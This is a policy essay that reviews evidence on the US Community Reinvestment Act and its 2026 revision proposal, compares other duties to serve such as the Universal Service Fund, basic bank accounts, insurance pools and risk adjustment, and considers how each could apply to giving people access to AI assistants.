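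| Study | What it measured | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bhutta | New bank mortgages in the largest metropolitan areas, 1994–2002 | Up about 4%, then 8% |
| Berry and Lee | New mortgages in neighboring tracts, 1995–2002 | No effect found, but a range of −17% to 23% |
| Butcher and Muñoz | Loans in each tract | More loans, especially for cars |
| Conway and colleagues | Debt of each person, 1999–2017 | No effect larger than about 2% |
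| Brevoort | Mortgages that banks made or bought | More bought, no more made |
| Ding and Nakamura | Mortgages in Philadelphia-area tracts that lost eligibility | Fewer bank loans, partly replaced |

Some of the disagreement arises because Bhutta counted new loans, while Conway and colleagues measured how much people owed. Someone who refinances a $150,000 mortgage gets a new loan but still owes about $150,000. In the late 1990s, the act increased refinancing and home improvement loans by about 8 percent in the largest areas, and some of these would have barely changed people's total debt. But it increased home purchase loans by a similar amount, and those do add to debt.

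Geography also affects the comparison. Bhutta's estimate for banks was only 3 percent across all metropolitan areas, which Conway and colleagues combined in their study. If banks made about two-thirds of the loans and other lenders did not change their lending, a 3 percent increase at banks would raise all new mortgages by about 2 percent. That is near the limit of what Conway and colleagues could detect, so the two studies disagree less than the figures of 8 percent and zero suggest.

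This evidence suggests that the act increased mortgage lending in big cities in the late 1990s, when regulators had just made it stricter and many banks wanted to merge, but that it has since had little or no effect on how much people near the 80 percent line borrow. One possible reason is that banks learned how to lend safely to lower-income borrowers and now do so on both sides of the line, as Federal Reserve governor Randall Kroszner suggested in 2008. In that case, comparing the two sides would show no difference in lending, just as it would if the act had stopped having any effect.

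The household studies also leave out loans to small businesses and community development projects, which the act is also meant to encourage. A bank could finance affordable apartments without changing the tenants' debt.

### Whether the extra loans were too risky

If a bank already lends to everyone it considers profitable, the act can increase its lending only by getting it to lend to people it would otherwise refuse. Bhutta found some evidence of this. The extra home purchase loans in eligible tracts went disproportionately to people whom a bank would probably reject, judging by their income, loan size and other characteristics. Banks also kept a somewhat larger share of these loans instead of selling them, perhaps because the loans did not meet buyers' usual standards.

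A high chance of rejection does not necessarily mean a high chance of default, because banks' past decisions may have reflected discrimination as well as risk. The mortgage data contain no credit scores or repayment records. Banks might also have made some of these loans safer by checking applicants more carefully or requiring a course in managing money.

In *Did the Community Reinvestment Act (CRA) Lead to Risky Lending?* (2012), Agarwal, Benmelech and colleagues compared banks around the time of a CRA examination with banks that did not have one. In the six quarters around an examination, banks lent about 5 percent more per quarter, and loans made in that period defaulted about 15 percent more often. If 4 percent of loans would normally default, 4.6 percent would default instead.

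Critics replied that an examination covers several years of lending, so a bank has little to gain from lending more around the time of the examiners' visit. They also objected to the comparison group, because banks between examinations are still subject to the act and know the examiners will return.

Conway and colleagues found no increase in late payments, foreclosures or bankruptcies in eligible neighborhoods. This is reassuring about the act's overall effect, but they also found no increase in borrowing, so there may have been few extra loans to default on. Banks could still have made some riskier loans around examinations if these were too few to affect a neighborhood's default rate.

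The act is a weak explanation for the bad mortgages that preceded the 2008 financial crisis. Bhutta notes that banks mostly served low-risk borrowers, while lenders the act did not cover made many of the subprime loans.

### How a bank can shrink its duty

The tests become more demanding as a bank grows, so a bank near a size threshold has a reason to stay below it. A bank that crosses $1.649 billion in assets faces three tests instead of two and must report data on its small business and farm loans. The OCC and FDIC acknowledge that moving up a size category raises a bank's costs.

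The rules make the limit fairly easy to avoid. A bank keeps its smaller category if its assets were below the limit on December 31 of *either* of the last two years. It could alternate between $1.7 billion one December and $1.64 billion the next and never face the full tests. A bank might do this by selling some loans at the end of every second year, which need not prevent anyone from getting a loan. The harm would be greater if a bank turned borrowers away to stay small.

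Banks can also reduce their duty by closing branches. A bank's assessment area depends on where it has branches and cash machines, so a bank that closes its last branch in a city may no longer be assessed on how it serves that city, even if it still lends there online. The service test discourages this somewhat because examiners consider where a bank has opened and closed branches. But that test accounts for only a quarter of a large bank's rating, and smaller banks do not face it.

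The growth of lenders outside the act makes this problem worse. Suppose a branch in an eligible neighborhood brings in $50,000 a year after ordinary costs, and the bank spends $20,000 of that on its local obligations, leaving $30,000. If a mortgage company with no such obligations takes enough customers to reduce the $50,000 to $15,000, the bank loses $5,000 a year and has a reason to leave. If it does, neither lender has a duty to the neighborhood. People who deposit cash or need help in person lose most, because an online lender cannot easily replace a branch.

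Branches also close because customers have moved to banking apps, so a closure alone is not evidence that a bank wants to avoid the act. One remedy would be to extend the duty to nonbank lenders, as New York and Illinois did under state law in 2021. Jerome Powell, the Federal Reserve's chairman, supported the idea for federal law. Conway and colleagues think their results support this extension, and also suggest giving banks less credit under the act for loans they buy and quickly resell.

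### A new rule that a court blocked

Most of the current rules date from 1995, before people could easily get a mortgage online. Regulators have repeatedly tried to update them. The OCC adopted its own rule in 2020 and withdrew it the following year. In October 2023 all three regulators agreed on a rule under which they would have examined large banks' lending in some places where the banks had no branches.

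The American Bankers Association, the US Chamber of Commerce and other groups sued, arguing that the regulators had exceeded their authority, according to the ABA Banking Journal, a trade publication. On March 29, 2024, three days before the rule was due to take effect, a federal court in Texas blocked the regulators from enforcing it against the groups that had sued. The judge thought the groups would probably win, because the act ties a bank's community to its physical location. Regulators have continued to use the old rules for all banks.

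After the change of administration, the regulators proposed to withdraw the 2023 rule. In July 2026 the OCC and FDIC dropped their appeal, while the Federal Reserve said it still intended to rescind the rule, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC move to exit CRA appeal* (2026).

### The 2026 proposal

On July 31, 2026, the OCC and FDIC proposed to keep the basic system but apply its full version to far fewer banks. Under the proposal, summarized in OCC's *Community Reinvestment Act* (2026), banks with less than $1 billion in assets would count as small, and those with between $1 billion and $10 billion would count as intermediate. Only larger banks would face all three tests.

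The table covers the roughly 3,577 banks that the two agencies supervise under the act. It omits the special tests and individual plans that some banks use.

| Tests | Banks now | Share of assets now | Banks under the proposal | Share of assets under the proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lending only | 2,040 | 2.0% | 2,855 | 4.9% |
| Lending and community development | 1,060 | 4.6% | 636 | 9.7% |
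| Lending, investment and service | 477 | 93.4% | 86 | 85.4% |

The number of banks under the full rules would fall by 82 percent, but those banks' share of assets would fall by only 8 percentage points. The new limits might change little for a borrower in a city where several of the largest banks have branches, but they would matter more where most lending comes from regional and community banks. Regulators would no longer test the community development work of about 815 banks.

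The proposal would also narrow what examiners consider, usually to a bank's major types of lending. Under one option, these would be the two largest among mortgages, small business loans, farm loans and consumer loans, but consumer loans would count only if they made up most of the bank's lending to households and small firms or if the bank asked to include them. Examiners would also stop giving credit for deposit services, such as cheap checking accounts. That could hurt people who have never had a bank account, since account records can help someone without a credit score get a loan.

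Large banks would also no longer get credit for a grant if the recipient spent more than 15 percent of it on overhead. The agencies give the example of a group that used a bank's grant to advise lower-income homebuyers and provide health care to homeless people. It spent about a quarter of the money on internal expenses, so the grant would no longer count.

### The arguments for and against

The agencies argue that the size limits have not kept up with the growth of banks. In 1995 about 80 percent of banks counted as small, and the proposal would roughly restore that share. The largest category would hold 85.4 percent of assets, close to the 86.2 percent that large banks held in 1995.

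The proposal restores the old balance when measured by assets, but not by number of banks. About 20 percent of banks faced the full tests in 1995, when the tests applied to every bank that was not small. Only 2.4 percent would face them under the proposal. Most of the banks that would once have counted as large would fall into a new category with lighter requirements.

The agencies also want banks to spend less on paperwork and more on lending. They say some banks now put effort into types of loan that are a minor part of their business and rarely affect their ratings. They accept that banks might make fewer of these loans if examiners stop looking at them, but expect the effect to be small because banks usually make such loans for business reasons. If they are right, the act was not adding much of this lending. The risk is greatest where a type of loan is minor for the bank but important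 locally, as when a mortgage bank is also one of the few sources of farm loans in a rural county. The agencies' alternative would let examiners choose loan types separately for each area, which could cover such a case.

Community groups oppose the plan. ABC News' *Regulators propose overhaul to law governing how banks lend to income communities* (2026) quotes Jesse Van Tol, head of the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, who expects a significant drop in grants, particularly in rural areas. The coalition and many of its members receive money from banks under the act, so they have a financial interest in the outcome and know firsthand what the grants pay for.

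Ceres, a nonprofit that works with investors on environmental and social issues, warns in its *Comment in Opposition to OCC and FDIC Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) that banks of all sizes could do less in poor communities under the proposal. It asked the agencies to withdraw the proposal until they had published a thorough analysis of how it would affect those communities.

Banks with more than $1.649 billion in assets must currently report their small business and farm loans. The proposal would also raise that threshold to $10 billion, exempting about 390 banks. Researchers would find it harder to see which neighborhoods these banks do not reach, and the separate federal data on small business lending will not begin until 2028.

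NCRC's *The Proposed 2026 CRA Rollbacks* also objects that the OCC and FDIC have asked the Texas court for a final judgment against themselves. The judgment they drafted would bar them from adopting rules that examine retail lending beyond the areas around a bank's branches, or that assess its deposit products. A later administration that wanted to bring online lending under the act would then probably need Congress to change the law.

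Studies of the act's effects give each side some support. If the current rules add little to household borrowing, easing them for smaller banks may not hurt borrowers much. But the studies also suggest that banks now meet part of their obligations by buying loans, and that the act worked best when examiners were strict and community groups were active. The proposal does little to restore those conditions, and it still ties assessment areas to branches even though the agencies recognize that banks' customers are increasingly spread out.

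In September, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked for more time to review the proposal, which runs to more than 400 pages (Sanneh, 2026, *House Dems seek extended comment period on Trump CRA rewrite*). The official comment deadline was October 13, and the agencies had not announced a final rule by early December 2026. The Federal Reserve did not join the proposal, although banking groups had wanted all three regulators to act together. If the OCC and FDIC adopt the proposal alone, two banks of the same size in the same city could face different tests because they have different regulators.

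## Which duties to serve could work for general-purpose AI

The Community Reinvestment Act pushes banks to serve poorer neighborhoods without paying them to, and it seems to have worked best when regulators and local groups applied the most pressure. Other duties to serve differ mainly in who covers the loss on an unprofitable customer. Four have run long enough to produce measured results: funds for phone and internet service, a legal right to a basic bank account, insurance pools for people whom insurers refuse, and extra payments to insurers for members who cost more.

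### Phone customers who pay for other people's connections

For most of the twentieth century, the Bell company had a near monopoly on American phone service. Lyons (2023), in *Assessing Broadband Affordability Initiatives*, explains that regulators kept local home service cheap by letting the company overcharge for long-distance and business calls. This works only if no one else can sell the overpriced calls. As an invented example, suppose a home line costs the company $30 a month and sells for $20, while a business customer's calls cost it $40 and sell for $60. Each business customer then covers the losses on two homes. If a rival that serves no homes sells the same calls for $45, the company loses the money that covered those losses.

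After the breakup of the monopoly, the United States moved toward an explicit charge on every phone company. Each now pays a share of its revenue from interstate and international voice calls into the Universal Service Fund, so none can undercut the others by avoiding the cost. The fund spends about $8 billion a year on rural networks and on discounts for low-income households, schools and health centers.

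The share will reach a record 48.3 percent in the first quarter of 2027 (Neenan, 2026, *USF Contribution Factor to Hit Record 48.3% in First Quarter of 2027*), up from 37.6 percent a year earlier (USAC, *Contribution Factors*). Companies may pass the charge on to customers, but they may not add more than the official rate (TLP, 2026, *FCC Announces Proposed USF Q3 Contribution Factor*). At the new rate, a customer with $10 of interstate charges could pay up to $4.83 extra.

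The rate is high partly because the revenue the fund can charge has fallen by more than 47 percent since late 2015, according to a news report on longform.social. People now send messages and make video calls over the internet, and the companies that carry them pay little or nothing into the fund. No one had to plan to avoid the charge, because customers moved to a technology it didn't cover.

The discounts have had modest effects. *Estimating the Impact of Low-Income Universal Service Programs*, a US Census Bureau working paper, found that two phone subsidies raised the share of low-income households with a telephone by 6.1 percent. Subsidizing the one-time connection fee was more cost-effective than Lifeline, the monthly discount, and automatic enrollment also helped.

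Most of the wireless Lifeline subsidy went to people who would have had a phone anyway. Research for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), cited in a Senate Commerce Committee document, found that only one in 20 households in the program subscribed because of the subsidy. With a discount of $9.25 a month, the program would spend $185 a month for each household it added. The other 19 households still had lower bills, which may have been worth paying for.

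The Connect America Fund, part of the Universal Service Fund, subsidized network building. It paid one internet provider in each underserved area to offer download speeds of at least 10 megabits per second at prices comparable to those in cities. This program had a different problem, because the providers themselves certified which addresses they served. *The Efficacy of the Connect America Fund* (Manda, Srinivasavaradhan and colleagues, 2024) checked 537,000 certified addresses in 15 states by entering them into the websites of four providers.

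The providers offered service at only 55 percent of those addresses and advertised the required speed at 33 percent. In some states AT&T served as few as 18 percent. The rules gave providers up to ten business days to connect a home, so a few of the unserved addresses may have been able to get service on request, but this is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Where Manda and colleagues could compare subsidized homes with unsubsidized neighbors in the same block, the subsidized homes got a better plan 27 percent of the time, and the typical gain in speed was 75 percent.

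The fund also has a legal weakness. On October 15, 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that the FCC had no authority to create USAC, the nonprofit company that has run the fund since 1997. Lide and Stokes (2026), in *Fifth Circuit Rules the FCC Lacked Authority to Create USAC*, explain that the decision directly affects only one quarterly charge, but its reasoning threatens the company's legal foundation. Consumer groups plan to challenge the decision. A similar fund for AI would need a statute specifying who collects the money.

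### A right to a basic bank account

According to EUbusiness' *Access to a basic payment account* (2011), around 30 million adults in the European Union had no bank account in 2011, and banks had refused 6 to 7 million of them. In 2014 the EU gave consumers a right to a basic account. The account must let them pay in money, withdraw cash, make transfers and direct debits, and pay by card and online, according to the nonprofit Finance Watch (2024). The right extends to homeless people and refugees.

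The banks bear the cost, at least at first. *Access to Banking Services*, a British government review of branch banking, says that customers ultimately pay for the services banks have to provide in person, and they probably pay for basic accounts too. If a basic account loses $30 a year and a bank has 50 other customers for each basic account, those customers need to pay only 60 cents a year each to cover the loss.

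A ban on refusals could have directly helped at most 20 to 23 percent of the unbanked people in the 2011 estimate. The others had not been refused, though some may have wanted an account that was cheaper or easier to open. Euronews (2024) reported that about three in ten people over 15 in Romania still had no account in 2021. The law's effect is hard to measure because countries collect their figures in different ways, a problem the European Commission noted in a 2025 report, according to A&O Shearman's *EC publishes second report on assembling payment account data under PAD* (2025).

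Britain has better evidence on how banks behave. Its nine largest providers of current accounts must offer a basic account with no fees and no overdraft. The Financial Conduct Authority, a regulator, had people ask for help in branches and by phone, and published the results in *Basic Bank Accounts* (2026). The Malvern Observer reported in *Banks told to improve access to basic accounts for vulnerable customers* that 28 percent of the 298 contacts were good or very good, 38 percent were fair, and 34 percent were poor or very poor.

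Staff often failed to mention the account, even to customers who seemed to qualify. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes examples of good and poor practice* (2026) adds that eligible customers frequently had to ask about it themselves. Banks also steered vulnerable people toward online applications for unsuitable products. A bank can therefore keep the account on its price list, refuse almost no one, and still open few accounts. After the tests, all nine banks promised improvements.

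### Insurance pools and the people insurers refuse

Before 2014, health insurers in most American states could turn down people who were already ill. Thirty-five states set up high-risk pools to insure those who were refused, usually for more than a healthy person would pay. The pools covered their losses with charges on insurers, state taxes or both, so other insurance customers and taxpayers shared the cost with the pools' members.

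Karen Pollitz of the health research group KFF reviewed the record of state high-risk pools in *High-Risk Pools for Uninsurable Individuals* (2017). The pools covered about 227,000 people in 2011 and lost more than $1.2 billion that year, or $5,510 per member, even after collecting high premiums. Most pools refused to pay for the illness that had brought a person there, typically for the first six to 12 months. Some states limited enrollment to control their losses, and Florida's pool stopped taking new members in 1991.

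A pool also makes it easier for ordinary insurers to turn people away, because they can point out that someone else will cover them. If the state then underfunds the pool, those people end up with poor coverage or on a waiting list.

### Extra payments for members who cost more

The Affordable Care Act replaced this arrangement in 2014. Insurers must now accept people whatever their health and may not charge sick people more. An insurer that attracts many sick members would lose money under these rules, so insurers with healthier members pay into a system that compensates it.

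Suppose two insurers are the same size, but one's members cost an average of $400 a month and the other's cost $560. The first pays the second $80 per member, leaving each with costs of $480 per member, so neither gains by avoiding sick people. The insurer with healthier members and its customers fund the transfer, not taxpayers. The real formula uses costs predicted from factors such as age and diagnoses, because repaying actual costs would leave insurers no reason to control them.

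Medicare, the federal program for older Americans, makes similar adjustments when it pays private insurers, but with public money. In 2004 it began to base more of each payment on members' diagnoses. *How Does Risk Selection Respond to Risk Adjustment?* (Brown, Duggan, Kuziemko and Woolston, 2014) found that private plans then began to enroll people with higher predicted costs, but attracted those who cost less than others with the same diagnoses. It found no evidence that total overpayments fell.

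Suppose the formula pays $8,000 a year for anyone with diabetes. An insurer earns $3,000 on someone with a mild case that costs $5,000, and loses $4,000 on someone with a severe case that costs $12,000. It now has a reason to look for people with mild diabetes, but not severe diabetes.

Insurers can also change which diagnoses are recorded. *Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2020) found that people in private Medicare plans had risk scores 6 to 16 percent higher than they would have had in the public program. More thorough diagnosis can benefit patients, but the extra payments cost the public billions of dollars.

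### The same questions for AI companies

To use any of these designs for AI, a government would have to decide which companies to bind, what they must provide and to whom. The table also includes graded service, the approach used in the Community Reinvestment Act.

| Design | Whom it would bind | What would count as service | Unit in place of the neighborhood | Likely way out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
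| Universal service fund | All AI companies above a low revenue limit | A subsidized plan, or a better model for a neglected language | Household or language | Sell AI inside products that the charge doesn't cover |
| Right to a basic assistant | The largest providers of chat assistants | A free assistant with minimum limits and quality | Person | Make the free version hard to find |
| Shared pool | AI companies that jointly fund one assistant | Use of the shared assistant | Language or disability | Send more costly users to the pool |
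| Payments for costly users | All large providers of assistants | Regular use at a tested quality | Language or disability | Attract the cheapest users in each group |
| Graded service | The largest developers and providers | Coverage and error rates, compared with competitors' | Language, region or income group | Earn credit for easy projects |

The cause of the exclusion should determine whether the duty falls on the developer of a model or on the company that deploys it. Only the developer can give Hindi a more efficient token vocabulary or train the model on more Yoruba text. A clinic that builds a chatbot on the model can choose a different model. It also knows which patients it serves and can offer a phone line to those the chatbot fails. The developer usually doesn't know who those patients are.

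A rule could therefore require developers to publish how well their models work in each language, and require large consumer services to offer a minimum level of access. A company that both builds and runs an assistant, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, would have both duties. The developer of an open-weight model may have no continuing contact with users, so a duty to serve them would have to apply to whoever hosts the model.

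Quality is harder to define for an AI assistant than for a bank account or an internet connection. An inspector can check whether a customer can withdraw cash, or measure a connection in megabits per second, but no single number measures how useful an assistant is. A fixed standard would also become outdated quickly, since an assistant that met a high standard in August 2025 would look poor beside the free ones of late 2026.

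American internet subsidies partly avoid this problem by comparing rural service with service in cities. An AI rule could similarly limit how many more mistakes an assistant makes in one language than in another. On one test, GPT-5 made almost twice as many mistakes in Yoruba as in French, so a limit of 1.25 times as many would have required a large improvement in Yoruba. But a company could also comply by making its assistant worse in French, so the rule would also need a minimum score for every language.

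Language is probably the best replacement for the neighborhood, because it is easy to detect and affects both the cost and the quality of an answer. But it misses poor people who speak a well-served language. An AI company doesn't know users' incomes, so a discount for poor users would have to rely on something like enrollment in a public benefit, as Lifeline does. Disability is also hard to detect, so people would have to disclose it or a survey would have to measure it.

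The biggest differences in AI use are between countries, and these are the hardest for any duty to reduce. The US government can require an American company to serve Americans but is unlikely to require it to serve Nigerians at a loss. Nigeria could impose its own duty, but a company that earns little there might leave. If a country's users bring in $2.4 million a year after costs and complying with the duty costs $3 million, a company that seeks only profit will withdraw.

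Profitable customers can also move to companies the duty doesn't cover, as borrowers did when they went to nonbank lenders. Suppose a company earns $2 a month on each of its 3 million English speakers and loses $2 a month on each of 1 million users of a language that costs more to serve. It makes $4 million a month. If a smaller rival without the duty takes 2 million of the English speakers, the company only breaks even, and if it loses any more, it has a reason to shut down the service. A fund that charges both companies avoids this problem. But a business that uses AI heavily could still avoid the charge by running an open-weight model on its own computers.

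### The cost of a language that needs three times the tokens

An example shows how a subsidy might be set. Suppose a company charges every user $7 a month for an assistant and spends $3 of that on support, payment fees and other overheads. A typical English speaker uses a million tokens a month, which cost the company $2 to compute. The same conversations in another language take 3 million tokens and cost $6.

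English margin: 7 − 3 − 2 = $2

Other language's margin: 7 − 3 − 6 = −$2

The right subsidy depends on what it has to achieve.

| Goal | Subsidy per user per month | Yearly cost for 1 million users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Break even on each user | $2 | $24 million |
| Earn as much per user as in English | $4 | $48 million |
| Earn as much per token as in English | $8 | $96 million |

A $2 subsidy would stop a company with plenty of computing power from losing money on each user of the other language, but the company would still have more reason to advertise to English speakers. The $4 subsidy makes both groups equally profitable. If computing power is scarce, each user of the other language takes the place of three English speakers, who would together bring in $6. The subsidy then has to be $8 to raise the company's margin on that user from −$2 to $6.

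Each person would pay little if enough people shared the cost. A fund could cover the $48 million by charging 50 million subscribers 8 cents a month each.

The right subsidy would also change quickly. If computing costs fell to a quarter of their original level, a company would earn $3.50 a month from each English speaker and $2.50 from each user of the other language, without any subsidy. At the 13-fold annual fall that Epoch AI estimated for a fixed level of performance, this would take between six and seven months. A company that still received the $4 subsidy would then earn $6.50 a month from each user of the other language and have a reason to lobby for the payment to continue.

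Paying for every extra token would also discourage the company from using fewer. Suppose $20 million of work on the vocabulary would halve the language's token count. At the original computing cost, the company would save $3 per user per month. With a million users, it would save $36 million a year and recover the $20 million in under seven months. But if the subsidy only covers the extra cost compared with English, it would fall from $4 to $1 after the improvement. The company would still earn $2 per user, so it would not recover the $20 million.

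A better formula would pay every company that serves the language the same amount per user, based on a common estimate of what that service costs. A company that found a cheaper method could keep the savings until the next review. The formula would still need protection from tricks like those Medicare plans use. For example, a company could count bilingual people as speakers of the subsidized language, or look for speakers who ask only a few short questions.

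A one-time grant may work better for a small language. With 20,000 users, the same $20 million improvement would take about 28 years to pay for itself, so no company is likely to fund it. Once someone publishes the work, every developer can use it.

### What governments and companies have tried

Malta has gone furthest in giving its people a paid AI assistant. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) and the Maltese government announced a free year of ChatGPT Plus for everyone who completes a course on using AI, which the University of Malta developed. Residents aged 14 and over can take the course and can choose Microsoft 365 Personal instead of ChatGPT Plus, according to The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for 'AI għal Kulħadd' programme* (2026). In the first seven weeks, more than 29,000 people started the course and 15,839 finished it.

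The Maltese newspaper Illum reports in *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma' OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva* that about 50,000 people had applied and 32,000 had finished by early November. TechRadar's *OpenAI is giving everyone in this country free access to ChatGPT Plus* puts Malta's population at about 575,000, so roughly 5.6 percent of the population had finished in less than six months. The share is somewhat higher among people old enough to take part.

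Nobody has published how many of the 32,000 were new to AI. People who volunteer for a course on AI may well have been using a free assistant already, in which case the program improved their service but did not increase the number of people served. The course is also an obstacle for people who struggle to read or have little time, though it may help those who finish it get more from the assistant.

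It is also unclear who pays. At the US price of $20 a month, 32,000 subscriptions would cost about $7.7 million a year, but a government buying in bulk would probably pay less. The minister responsible has refused to publish the contract because it contains commercially sensitive information, but has offered to show it to an opposition member in confidence. Without seeing the terms, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI is selling a public service, giving away a long free trial, or doing something in between.

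Other public agreements cover narrower groups. OpenAI works with the school systems of Estonia and Greece. In September 2026 it agreed to waive license fees for American federal, state, local and tribal governments and to halve their usage charges (OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*). That agreement gives AI tools to public employees, and residents benefit only if public services improve.

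OpenAI has also proposed a "Right to AI", which its head of policy set out in August 2025 (Lehane (2025), in *To get AI right, it should be a right*). The proposal calls for useful free tools to be widely available, but the right would not include "unmediated access to the most advanced frontier systems". It also covers AI education, safety testing, and the freedom to switch assistants and take one's data along.

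It leaves open how good the free tool would have to be and who could complain if it fell short. Lehane says most of OpenAI's users already have free accounts, so the right as described might require the company to do little more than it does now. The European right to a bank account at least lists the services a bank must provide.

OpenAI returned to the idea in April 2026 in a 13-page paper on industrial policy. Its proposals include a "right to AI" for schools, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Backs 32-Hour Workweeks and Portable Benefits in New Policy Paper*. In Goldman's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), critics said the company's ideas were a cover for avoiding regulation. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* points out that OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have created a public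 computing cluster called CalCompute. It adds that OpenAI may have objected to state regulation or to other details of the bill rather than to its general goals. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024, but a 2025 California law revived the plan for CalCompute.

Some researchers think access should not depend on companies. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) argues that paid tiers and usage quotas already divide people by what they can afford, and that universal access will not happen by default. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that public institutions should host models as well as publish them. It says a free model does little for someone without the computers to run it, so governments should also pay for data, adaptation and everyday use.

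Switzerland has built a model of this kind. In September 2025 two public universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, an open-weight model trained on text in more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh. About 40 percent of the training text was not in English. Training on a language doesn't guarantee good answers in it, and Apertus was well behind the best commercial models.

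There is also an international standard for digital public goods, but no AI system had met it by July 2026, according to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026). Work to adapt the standard to AI is under way. The paper warns that a model that benefits the public in one country may not do so in another.

Proposals to extend community reinvestment to technology companies have so far focused mainly on finance. *Case for CA State CRA*, an advocacy paper, argues for a California version of the Community Reinvestment Act, partly because the federal act doesn't cover fintech lenders. Such a law could affect AI that a lender uses to approve loans, but it would not make an AI developer responsible for who can use its assistant.

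A more immediate possibility is that AI companies will pay for internet connections. In *USF Reform Could Put Hyperscalers, Data Centers on the Hook* (Keith, 2026), former FCC officials and broadband advocates say that reform of the Universal Service Fund could add large cloud companies and other heavy users of the internet to the fund's shrinking contribution base. The money would help people who can't reach any assistant because they are offline, but only in the United States, where a lack of connections explains much less of the gap than it does worldwide.

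### The case against a duty

Falling costs are probably the best reason to wait before imposing a duty to serve. Phone lines and rural cables stay expensive for decades, whereas an AI user who loses a company money may become profitable within months. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* puts the number of ChatGPT users at 1 billion, across all income levels, and no law required the company to serve them. A duty based on this year's costs could subsidize companies for serving people they would soon serve anyway.

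But cheaper computing doesn't supply the text a language is missing, and the language may never have enough paying speakers to justify the cost of collecting it. Falling prices also haven't narrowed the relative gap in AI use between richer and poorer countries so far. The argument from falling prices is therefore much stronger against a permanent computing subsidy than against a grant for language data.

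Mandates can also protect large companies from competition. Suppose a duty requires each company to test its AI in 50 languages, at a cost of $2 million a year. That is 2 cents per user for a company with 100 million users and $20 per user for one with 100,000. Exempting small companies would fix this but give companies a reason to stay small or split up. National deals carry a similar risk, because students given a free year of ChatGPT Plus may go on to pay for it. Vouchers for any approved assistant would be fairer to competitors, though someone would have to decide which assistants to approve.

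Many of the Americans who don't use AI probably don't want it. Experience with Lifeline suggests that discounts for everyone who qualifies would go mostly to people who already use AI. Public agencies might also treat a right to an AI assistant as a reason to close phone lines and offices, which would leave people who declined the assistant worse off.

Companies can also comply on paper without providing the service. Internet providers certified addresses they did not serve, and British banks failed to mention accounts they were required to offer. An AI company could translate its menus into 100 languages and leave the answers poor in most of them. Detecting this would be cheaper than detecting the banks' omissions, since a tester can put thousands of matched questions to an assistant. The tests would have to come from someone the company doesn't choose, and the company must not know the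 questions in advance.

### Which remedies carry over

The case is strongest for grants for missing language data and better token vocabularies. They pay for work that companies have little commercial reason to do, they don't need constant adjustment as computing gets cheaper, and every developer can use the results if they are public. Iceland's work with OpenAI on Icelandic shows that a small country can organize something similar. A modest charge on large AI companies could pay for the grants, or a government could use general taxes and avoid having to decide which revenue comes from AI.

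A right to a basic assistant would be fairly cheap to add, because most large providers already have a free version. It would matter most if companies began to cut those versions back, whether everywhere or only where advertising brings in little. The law would have to list what the free version includes, as the European account rules do, and bind only the largest providers. It would not improve quality in neglected languages unless it set a minimum standard for each language.

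Payments for costly users fit a narrower case, where an assistant already works well in a language but loses money on the people who speak it. In the example above, this stage might last only months, so a permanent system of transfers, with audits to prevent gaming, would probably cost more than it is worth. That could change if the best assistants become much more expensive to run and companies ration them.

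A shared pool makes sense as a last resort for languages that no company will serve well, perhaps through a publicly hosted model like Apertus. But as the American health pools show, a pool that depends on yearly budgets can end up with waiting lists and worse service, and companies can use its existence to justify doing less themselves.

Graded service is the hardest duty to transfer to AI. Bank regulators can hold up a merger, but no agency routinely has to approve an AI company's expansion. Government purchasing is a possible substitute. A government that buys assistants for its employees could require suppliers to publish coverage and error rates by language, and could prefer those that do well. A company that sells little to governments could ignore this, but the figures that suppliers publish would still show customers and competitors which groups are served badly, and some of those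 groups may be worth competing for.
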